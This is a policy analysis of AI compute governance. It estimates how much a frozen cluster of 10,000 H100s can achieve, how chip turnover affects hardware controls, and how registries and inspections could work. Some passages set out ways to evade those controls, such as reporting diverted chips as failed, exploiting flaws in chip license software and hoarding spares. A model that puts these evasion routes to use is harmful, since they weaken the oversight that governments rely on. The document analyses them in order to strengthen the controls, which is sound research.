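Each purchase is another chance for something to go wrong. If p is the probability that a single purchase exposes the operator or ends in seizure, and each purchase is independent of the others, then all k purchases go through with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to an operator who wants to run a cluster for ten years. It counts the original purchase as well as the refreshes.

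| Policy | Purchases | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refresh | 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Refresh once, after five years | 2 | 4% | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| Refresh every three years | 4 | 8% | 19% | 34% | 59% |

The values of p are illustrative. The true rate is unknown because court cases reveal only some of the failed purchases, and nobody can count the successful ones that went unnoticed.

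The risks of successive purchases are also probably not independent. Exposure can become more likely with each purchase, because investigators may already be watching a supplier or because rules have tightened since the last deal. If the risk of exposure were 5 percent for the first purchase, 10 percent for the second and 20 percent for the third, the combined risk would be 32 percent, compared with 14 percent if it stayed at 5 percent for each purchase.

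The formula can also overstate the risk. Suppose half of all operators have a supplier that never fails them, while the other half face a 20 percent risk of failure on each purchase. The average risk on the first purchase is 10 percent, and applying that rate to everyone gives a 41 percent risk over five purchases. Only 34 percent of operators would actually fail, because the half with reliable suppliers never do. An operator that has completed five purchases probably has a reliable supplier, so its estimated risk on the sixth falls to about 5 percent.

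Counting a refresh as one purchase may understate the operator's risk. Sellers in Shenzhen deal in single servers or small batches. If filling the example cluster took 1,250 separate deals, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 71 percent. Many failures would be minor, such as the loss of a deposit or one server, but any of them could lead investigators to the other deals.

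A permissive state that buys openly faces little risk from exposure, so p is better read as the chance that a supplier or its government refuses the order. Refusals are even less independent of one another than discoveries are. A government that has blocked one purchase will normally block the next until its policy changes, so the state's chance of getting replacements depends mostly on a few political decisions and very little on how many purchases it attempts.

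## What a cluster can still do if its chips are never replaced

An owner who never refreshes a cluster avoids the markups, license applications and risk of exposure that come with every further purchase, but the cluster's chips get no faster while everyone else's improve. The argument that building once is enough depends on how much 10,000 H100s can do despite being slower than newer chips.

### A training run on 10,000 H100s

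Developers measure a training run by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) that its chips perform. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Real runs fall well short of that. At 40 percent of peak, a run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, comes to

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

By Epoch AI's estimates, that is about one and a half times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and four fifths of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The table shows how long the cluster would need to match the training computation of these models and two later ones from xAI, and to reach two legal thresholds.

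| Target | Operations | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 29 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 61 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 111 days |
| California SB 53 threshold | 10^26 | 293 days |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.7 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.0 years |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, and it puts extra duties on the developer. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26. The example cluster reaches the EU threshold in a month and the California threshold in under ten months.

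It is much further from current frontier runs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so some newer models have probably used more. Chip failures make little difference to the times in the table, because few well-cooled chips fail within four years.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Four years is a long time to wait for one model. The owner can shorten the wait without buying anything, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Effective compute puts the two together:

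E = C × a^t

C is the number of operations in the run, a is the yearly gain from better algorithms, and t is the number of years since a reference date. If a is 2, a run next year does as well as a run twice its size this year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure that gain, as the fall in the computation needed for a given capability or as the rise in capability from a given amount of computation. An owner who never replaces the cluster's chips benefits from both, by repeating old results sooner or by getting better ones in the same 90 days.

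Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, which means it grew by a factor of 2.83 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year, based on the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. That estimate has the advantage of including gains from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. But one of its key inputs, the effect of extra computation on task length, comes from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

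*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. Training budgets grew about 4.1-fold a year over the period that estimates of algorithmic progress cover, so gains attributed to the passage of time may have come partly from scale. A cluster that can't grow would miss any future improvement that helps only much larger runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not determine whether scale contributed to past gains, because its data had too few starting models of widely different sizes. The example cluster is at least big enough to use whatever worked at the frontier in 2023 and 2024.

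The next table shows how many days the cluster would need to match a run of Grok 4's size as algorithms improve. The 1.5-fold column is an illustrative low case in which most of the measured progress depended on scale.

| Years of progress since Grok 4 | 1.5× a year | 2.83× a year | 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,463 days | 1,463 days | 1,463 days |
| 1 | 975 | 517 | 418 |
| 2 | 650 | 183 | 119 |
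| 3 | 433 | 65 | 34 |
| 5 | 193 | 8 | 3 |

Even in the low case, waiting five years shortens a four-year run to about six months. The figures in the bottom right of the table are less reliable, because they assume that a fast trend holds for five years and that the owner knows every new method as soon as it exists.

The owner may well not know these algorithmic improvements. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes large companies spending heavily on experiments to find out which training recipes work. It also notes that Grok 4, despite training on more data than any earlier model, did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect it lacked their algorithmic improvements. An isolated group would have to rely on published work, recruits and leaks, or run its own experiments. Giving half the chips to experiments would double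 each of the times in the table, which sets the owner back about eight months if algorithms improve 2.83-fold a year.

Improving algorithms also limit how long a single run is worth continuing. Suppose a run keeps the methods it started with and has to finish by a fixed date. A run of T years must start T years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to

T × a^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 / ln a, or about 11.5 months if a is 2.83. A longer run would achieve less than a shorter one that started later with better methods. Epoch AI has applied similar reasoning to ordinary developers, who also benefit from waiting because chips get cheaper and their budgets grow. The owner of a frozen cluster has neither advantage, so it can sensibly train for longer. Its largest worthwhile run is around 1.2 × 10^26 operations, roughly a quarter of the number used to train Grok 4.

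### Models that somebody else trained

The owner may not need to train anything, because it could run open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the most capable of these had trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* measured a longer lag in cyber capabilities, of six to seven months in October.

Running such a model takes a small part of the cluster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes one terabyte and fits in the memory of 16 H100s. The cluster could run about 600 copies at once, each handling many requests.

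The same chips should also do more useful work over time. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from newer chips and price competition, so a cluster that keeps its old chips benefits only from the part that comes from better models and software. Epoch AI expects those gains to let smaller, cheaper models quickly match today's frontier models.

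The strongest argument for building once is probably that old chips can run newly published models, but this makes the owner dependent on other companies to buy new chips, train models on them and give the models away. If developers stopped publishing weights, the owner would have only the models it had already downloaded and whatever it could train itself. Future models may also need more memory than old chips have, or use number formats that old chips process slowly.

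A trained model can outlast the cluster, too. The weights are a file that fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy can run the model on rented or second-hand chips. If inspectors seized the hardware in its second year, the owner could still use every model it had finished and copied by then.

### A shrinking share of the world's computation

The case looks much weaker once the cluster has to compete. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported. The example cluster would have been about one part in 1,500. If world capacity grows 2.6 times a year, a frozen cluster's share falls by a factor of

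2.6^5 ≈ 119

in five years, to about one part in 178,000.

The 2.6 is Epoch AI's latest figure, from November 2026, and it measures capacity in 8-bit operations. Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for other quantities, and they give quite different results over five years. Its figure of 2.5, for example, covers the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which is new supply rather than the total in use.

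| What is growing | Growth per year | Fall in a frozen cluster's relative size after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 98-fold |
| 8-bit computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 119-fold |
| Total stock, 2025 | 3× | 243-fold |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 380-fold |
| Capacity for running AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 2,060-fold |
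| Computation in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 3,125-fold |

The growth rates of sales and stock are easy to reconcile. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold, so the stock at the start of 2025 was about 1.35 times the installations of 2024. If installations grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and nobody retired old chips, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold that year, and its growth would then slow toward 2.5-fold a year. On that path, the five-year fall would be about 108-fold, so 119 is a reasonable rough estimate.

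These rates may not last. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, more than twice the later rate. It sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. If world capacity grew 1.5-fold a year, a frozen cluster's share would shrink only about eightfold in five years.

The largest single data center in Epoch AI's records around mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, 70 times that of the example cluster. Its capital cost was $35 billion. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months.

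### Fixed and moving targets

A frozen cluster can become much more capable while falling far behind. Suppose the frontier's largest runs start at F operations and grow h-fold a year, and that both sides use the same algorithms. The cluster's effective compute relative to the frontier is then

(C × a^t) / (F × h^t × a^t) = (C / F) × h^(−t)

At 2.83 times a year, better algorithms would multiply what the cluster gets from a 90-day run by about 180 in five years. Competitors who use the same algorithms would gain by the same factor, so the algorithmic gain a cancels out of the comparison and would not narrow the gap.

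Which of the two matters depends on the owner's goal. Some dangerous uses have a roughly fixed threshold, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen for which the target population has no vaccine. If training a model good enough for that takes 10^28 operations with today's methods, a 90-day run on the cluster would be enough after about five and a half years if methods become 2.83 times as efficient each year, or after about 14 years if they become 1.5 times as efficient. Other data centers don't affect that date unless their owners use them to develop a vaccine or another defense.

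A cluster that kept its original chips would fall further behind its competitors each year. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 16 times the training compute of a 90-day run on the example cluster, which put the cluster about a year behind the frontier. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms improved 2.83-fold a year, the cluster would fall about another seven months behind every year and be roughly four years behind after five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the same fivefold growth, continued until 2030, would allow runs about 3,000 times larger than today's. The cluster would also have more competitors at its own level. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

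A model that finds software flaws is useful to an attacker only until defenders find and fix the same flaws with better tools. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026, listed in *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced cyber incidents, even as stronger models came out. Three months is too short to show that defenders will keep up, but an attacker would presumably find the work harder with a model several years old than with a new one.

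### How quickly a model loses its customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) is the fullest measurement of how models lose value. It uses sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies and can switch between them by changing one line of text. Zhang, Zhang and Xu rebuilt weekly sales for 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026 from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages and more recent official data. They multiplied each version's tokens by its list price and tracked its share of the marketplace's paid revenue from the fourth week, so that the launch period would not distort the result.

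The median frontier model version lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks and 96 percent within a year. Developers typically stopped serving a version after 16 months. The weights did not change, so all of the loss came from obsolescence. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer versions from rival companies, and most of the rest went to the developer's own newer versions. Price changes explained almost none of the loss.

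Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model of how customers choose. In it, an unchanged version loses share at a rate of

θ × rivals' average growth in capability

They estimate θ at 2.74 (standard error 0.37), with capability measured in standard deviations across the models on sale. A lead of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about 15. The estimate comes from comparing versions, so unmeasured differences in quality could affect it, but the formula predicted the average decline across 12 kinds of use quite well.

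For the owner of a frozen cluster, this is evidence about relative capability. A hidden operator selling access to a single model would lose most of its market share in a year, even if its chips still worked well. Its income might fall more slowly. Median revenue for a frontier version still on sale after a year was only 8 percent lower in dollars, because OpenRouter had grown so quickly. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the drop would have been 67 to 78 percent. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models, and companies that have built a model into their own systems probably switch more slowly.

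The decline varies widely by task. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks for programming and in about seven months for role-play, but did not decline for translation. Translation may require a nearly fixed level of quality, so a model that reaches it remains adequate. An operator that needs a model for such work has little reason to replace the model or the chips.

Where the decline is fast, a new model at least partly restores the operator's position, and the old chips can usually run it. Know-how also keeps its value better than any single version does. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses 39 to 50 percent of its value a year. An isolated team would have to keep learning to offset even that slower loss, and it would have fewer outside colleagues to learn from.

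### Russia's supercomputers since 2021

Russia offers a partial natural experiment in what happens when owners cannot lawfully replace a cluster's chips. In 2021 Yandex, the country's largest search company, and Sberbank, its largest bank, were operating lawfully bought machines that ranked high on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, export controls prevented both companies from lawfully buying more Nvidia accelerators.

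The table tracks the seven Russian systems that RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021) listed that November. The June 2026 ranks of the first four come from TOP500 (2026). The other 2026 ranks come from OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026), a Russian technology site's summary of the newest list.

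| System and owner | November 2021 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis, Yandex | 19 | 101 | 107 |
| Galushkin, Yandex | 36 | 134 | 140 |
| Lyapunov, Yandex | 40 | 161 | 172 |
| Christofari Neo, Sberbank | 43 | 167 | 181 |
| Christofari, Sberbank | 72 | 257 | 273 |
| Lomonosov-2, Moscow State University | 241 | off the list | off the list |
| Grom, MTS | 294 | off the list | off the list |

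All five Russian systems on the newest list were already listed in 2021. Chervonenkis has since fallen from 19th place to 107th because other owners built faster machines. Its listed performance is unchanged at 21.53 petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second). Yandex's *Supercomputers* gives the 2021 rank and the same performance figure as the June 2026 list.

One of those owners, Nebius, grew out of Yandex's former Dutch parent company and could still buy new chips. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Nebius's new system in Iceland entered the June 2025 list at number 13, with more than ten times the peak performance of Chervonenkis, which had slipped to 79th. Kazakhstan, which is not under the same sanctions, had two clusters of Nvidia H200s on the 2026 lists.

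The Russian machines can still do useful work. OpenNET counts 3,776 A100s in Yandex's three, which together have roughly an eighth of the example cluster's computing power. If Yandex could use them as one machine at 40 percent of peak, they would perform about 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and reach the EU's threshold in about eight months. Yandex says they are dedicated to machine learning for its search engine, assistant and other products.

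These ranks are weak evidence of AI capability, though. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly needs. An old result can also stay on the list without a new test, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that every chip still works. The list's total performance is also growing much more slowly than AI computing. It rose 4.5 percent in the six months to November 2026, and TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Russia has probably fallen much further in AI computing than on the list.

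Unlisted machines could support the opposite conclusion. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) points out that the ranking covers only systems whose owners submit results. A Russian company with smuggled accelerators would have good reason not to submit any. Even a very large machine can be left out. LineShine, in Shenzhen, first appeared in the newest list, in June 2026, at number one.

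## How chip turnover affects controls on computing power

Governments could require chipmakers to build controls into new accelerators, but such a rule would not affect the A100s that Yandex already owns. The faster owners worldwide buy new chips and retire old ones, the sooner chips without controls become a small part of the world's computing power. Turnover may therefore help regulators even if it does little to reduce an existing cluster's computing power.

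### How quickly new chips crowd out old ones

Suppose that every accelerator sold after a certain date carries a control, such as a tamper-resistant counter of the operations it performs. The computing power sold each year grows by a fraction g, and each chip runs for n years. After t years, this share of installed computing power predates the control:

((1 + g)^(−t) − (1 + g)^(−n)) / (1 − (1 + g)^(−n))

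The formula holds while t is less than n, and the share is zero after that. If sales don't grow, the share is 1 − t/n. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold yearly growth (g = 1.5) and two slower rates.

| Yearly growth in computing power sold | Chip life | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3 years | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5-fold | 6 years | 16% | 2% | 0% |
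| 2.5-fold | 9 years | 16% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1.5-fold | 3 years | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5-fold | 6 years | 39% | 12% | 0% |
| 1.5-fold | 9 years | 43% | 18% | 6% |
| None | 3 years | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| None | 6 years | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| None | 9 years | 78% | 56% | 33% |

At the current pace of sales, new chips far outnumber old ones whether chips last six years or nine, so chip life becomes important only if sales slow down. Controls could therefore spread quickly even if the claim that chips are obsolete in three to five years is wrong.

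But uncontrolled chips' share of the world's computing power can shrink quickly while the amount of computing power they provide falls much more slowly. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If that stock grew 2.7-fold during the year, it would reach about 40 million. If a control then took effect and chips lasted six years, 84 percent of the uncontrolled computing power would still be running four years later. That would be about 34 million H100-equivalents, enough for 3,400 clusters of 10,000 H100s, but only 2 percent of the world's total.

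Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made an early version of the argument from turnover. He proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the model in their memory so that inspectors could later check what the owner had trained. He acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find many of them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones improved, but said they would set a lower limit on the size of training run that inspectors could reliably detect.

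That limit could be quite high. If one in a thousand of 40 million uncontrolled H100-equivalents went missing, an operator that collected all the missing ones would have 40,000. In 90 days, these could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold for frontier models.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more optimistic and compares old chips to leaded gasoline and the ozone-depleting products that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol. In both cases, regulators set strict rules for new production and tolerated a transition of several years. The comparison works for the share of chips under control, but less well for the danger, because ozone damage depends on total emissions, while a single uncontrolled cluster could be enough to train a dangerous model.

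The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also relies on chips being short-lived. It would approve sales of AI chips between member states by default, but not sales of chipmaking equipment, because chips typically last "only a few years" and a factory can produce them for much longer. The distinction is sensible, but a few years is closer to how long chips are used for frontier training than to how long they physically last. A country that left the treaty could keep running inference on its last shipment of chips for most of a decade.

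### What engineers can build, and when

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives examples and a rough indication of whether each would work on existing chips.

| Readiness | Examples | Works on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections | yes |
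| Near-term | chip registries, location checks based on signal delay | yes, or on recent chips |
| Needs research and development | tamper-resistant operation counters, hardware off-switches | mostly no |
| Speculative | networking limits built into chips | no |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. Most of them also depend on turnover, because a feature such as an off-switch has to be part of the chip. Counting chips doesn't depend on turnover, since an inspector can count old ones as easily as new ones.

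Ansari writes that mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to deploy widely enough. He credits both figures to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne and colleagues wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the think tank's summary, the first figure covers only the time leading firms would need to make existing security features resist tampering, not the time governments would need to agree on a mandate. The four-year deployment figure is given here as Ansari cites it.

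CNAS's January 2024 estimate implies that leading firms starting then would finish between mid-2025 and early 2028. In April 2026, Ansari still found no working prototype of an on-chip operation counter built for this purpose.

In the stock model, if chips last six years, controlled chips reach 90 percent of installed computing power after about 2.5 years at 2.5-fold growth, 4.2 years at 1.5-fold growth and 5.4 years with no growth. A deployment time of four years is therefore a cautious estimate if the boom continues and an optimistic one if sales level off.

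Ansari estimates that development and deployment together would take six to eight years or more, so a program that began in 2026 would finish between about 2032 and 2034, or later. He warns that governments may not have that long, because they can impose such controls only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. He thinks this could stop being true around 2032 in a pessimistic case and around 2036 in an optimistic one.

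Delaying a control also enlarges the stock of chips without it, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a control that takes four years to develop starts with about ten times as much uncontrolled computing power in the world as one that takes 18 months.

Controls that work on existing chips would avoid much of this delay. CNAS suggests sending early versions of an operating license to exported chips as a firmware update. An operating license is an electronic permission that a chip must renew periodically to keep working. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes separate verification hardware for data centers and concludes that governments could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. But both approaches need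 the owner's cooperation, and a hidden operator would refuse the update and keep inspectors out.

If new chips had built-in operating licenses, buying them once might not be enough to keep a cluster running at full performance. In one design that Ansari describes, a GPU drops to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would then do the work of 100 licensed ones. Ansari considers it implausible that even a government would physically alter thousands of chips one by one to defeat the lock. A flaw in the license software would be more useful to the owner, because one exploit might unlock every chip of that design.

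An operator that built its cluster before such licenses existed would be unaffected until its next hardware refresh, and one willing to leave its cluster as it is might never need to buy controlled chips.

### Old chips and better algorithms

Old chips could remain a problem even after they make up only a small share of installed computing power. Sastry and colleagues expect people who can't get the best chips to look for ways to use larger numbers of lower-grade ones. Matching 10,000 H100s would take roughly 30,000 second-hand A100s, which would cost about $57 million at the March 2026 price of $1,900 each. Servers and networking might triple that, and such a large order would probably push up the price, but the total could still be well below $400 million.

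Better algorithms also make old chips more capable. Sastry and colleagues write that progress in algorithms and hardware makes the computing needed for a given level of performance "somewhat less governable" every year. In the six-year example, the uncontrolled stock loses 16 percent of its computing power in four years. But its effective compute grows about 54-fold over the same period if algorithms improve 2.83-fold a year, and more than fourfold if they improve only 1.5-fold a year.

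Sastry and colleagues reply that the damage to regulation depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. As long as larger training runs give better results, the most capable models will come from a few developers whom governments can regulate through their chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) add in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that developers with more computing power can use their stronger models to build defenses. They conclude that governing the frontier as it moves will probably be enough.

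This answer works well where defenders can stay ahead, but less well for dangers with a fixed threshold, such as help with making a known pathogen. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls may only delay some capabilities, and say society should use the time to prepare.

The reply is weakest if governments stop frontier development altogether. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Barnett and Scher, 2025), favors building the ability to impose a worldwide halt, which it says might have to last for decades. Its open questions include how much computing power frontier systems will need and which chips governments would have to monitor during a halt.

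The second answer would change over time if research on algorithms continued during the halt. A training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,300 after five years if algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, or about 55 if they became 2.83 times as efficient each year. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and the frontier would no longer be moving ahead of the old chips.

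A halt could also end the sales growth that keeps old chips a small share of the total. The draft treaty mentions a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if governments can't prevent smuggling. The ban would leave no new chips to divert, but the existing stock would then shrink only through wear and deliberate removal. Wear would be slow, since about 92 percent of the chips would survive ten years if they failed at the same rate as Delta's H100s.

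### Hoarding and other suppliers

Buyers who want to avoid controls have a reason to stock up before the rules take effect. An owner planning to freeze the example cluster would need only about 410 spare cards to last five years, and regulators would probably not notice so few in a market of millions.

A hoard of chips large enough for a second cluster is harder to hide. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records, followed by random inspections to check that nobody is assembling the chips into unregistered clusters. They think coverage could be high because a few companies own most of the chips. They also accept that nobody could rule out a secret government data center.

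Buying from manufacturers that do not adopt the controls could be a more lasting way around them. If these manufacturers supplied a tenth of new computing power, the uncontrolled share in the six-year example would be about 12 percent after four years instead of 2 percent. The share would never fall below 10 percent, and the amount of uncontrolled computing power would grow with the market.

Controls could themselves push buyers toward such makers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes how China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. CSIS argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors have to offer an alternative.

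Aarne and Petrie propose letting rival blocs share control of the design. Each chip could carry two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs disagreed. They suggest this might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent but leave the proposal workable. Shared control could address the fear of a secret American backdoor, but it would not satisfy a buyer who wants no outside control.

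### Retired chips, resale and spare parts

Several proposals would track chips after their first sale. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry where manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds random audits and a unique identity for each chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have customs agencies seize undeclared hardware.

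Random checks can be effective even in a very large fleet. Suppose an owner has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips chosen at random will find at least one missing with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

The owner could avoid this by reporting the missing chips as failed. At Delta's failure rate, about 8,200 of a million H100s would fail each year. An owner who reported 20,000 failures could divert 11,800 working chips, more than enough for the example cluster. The inspector couldn't reject the figure as implausible, because Delta's small sample is consistent with failure rates of up to 3 percent.

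A registry therefore needs evidence of what happened to failed chips. For accelerators with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Applying the same rule to older chips would also deprive unofficial repair shops of parts, but lawful owners need those parts too, especially once the manufacturer stops supporting the chips.

Owners wouldn't have to destroy chips that still work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that accelerators need racks, cooling and networking, so an owner can show they are idle by stacking them on a table. Inspectors could check stored spares this way at little cost. They could also ask why an owner wants many more spares than it would need to replace worn-out chips.

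Opponents of tracking have good reasons for concern. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that a registry could expose private information or help corrupt or oppressive officials, and that attackers could misuse a remote off-switch. To limit these risks, they recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the rules at least once a year. Data-center AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so a registry could leave out ordinary computers.

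Restrictions on resale would also most hurt people with little money. Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, and he argues that blocking access without offering a supervised alternative pushes buyers into unmonitored channels. Buying second-hand accelerators is one of the cheapest ways for a university or a small company to get its own computing power. Letting them buy from registered resellers would preserve most of that benefit, though it would add some paperwork.

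Such a registry would do little about a permissive state that refuses to join. It would be more useful against a private group assembling a hidden cluster from retired or stolen chips. Governments may still have time to set one up, since Ansari rates chip registries as near-term and most of the hyperscalers' accelerators are still young.
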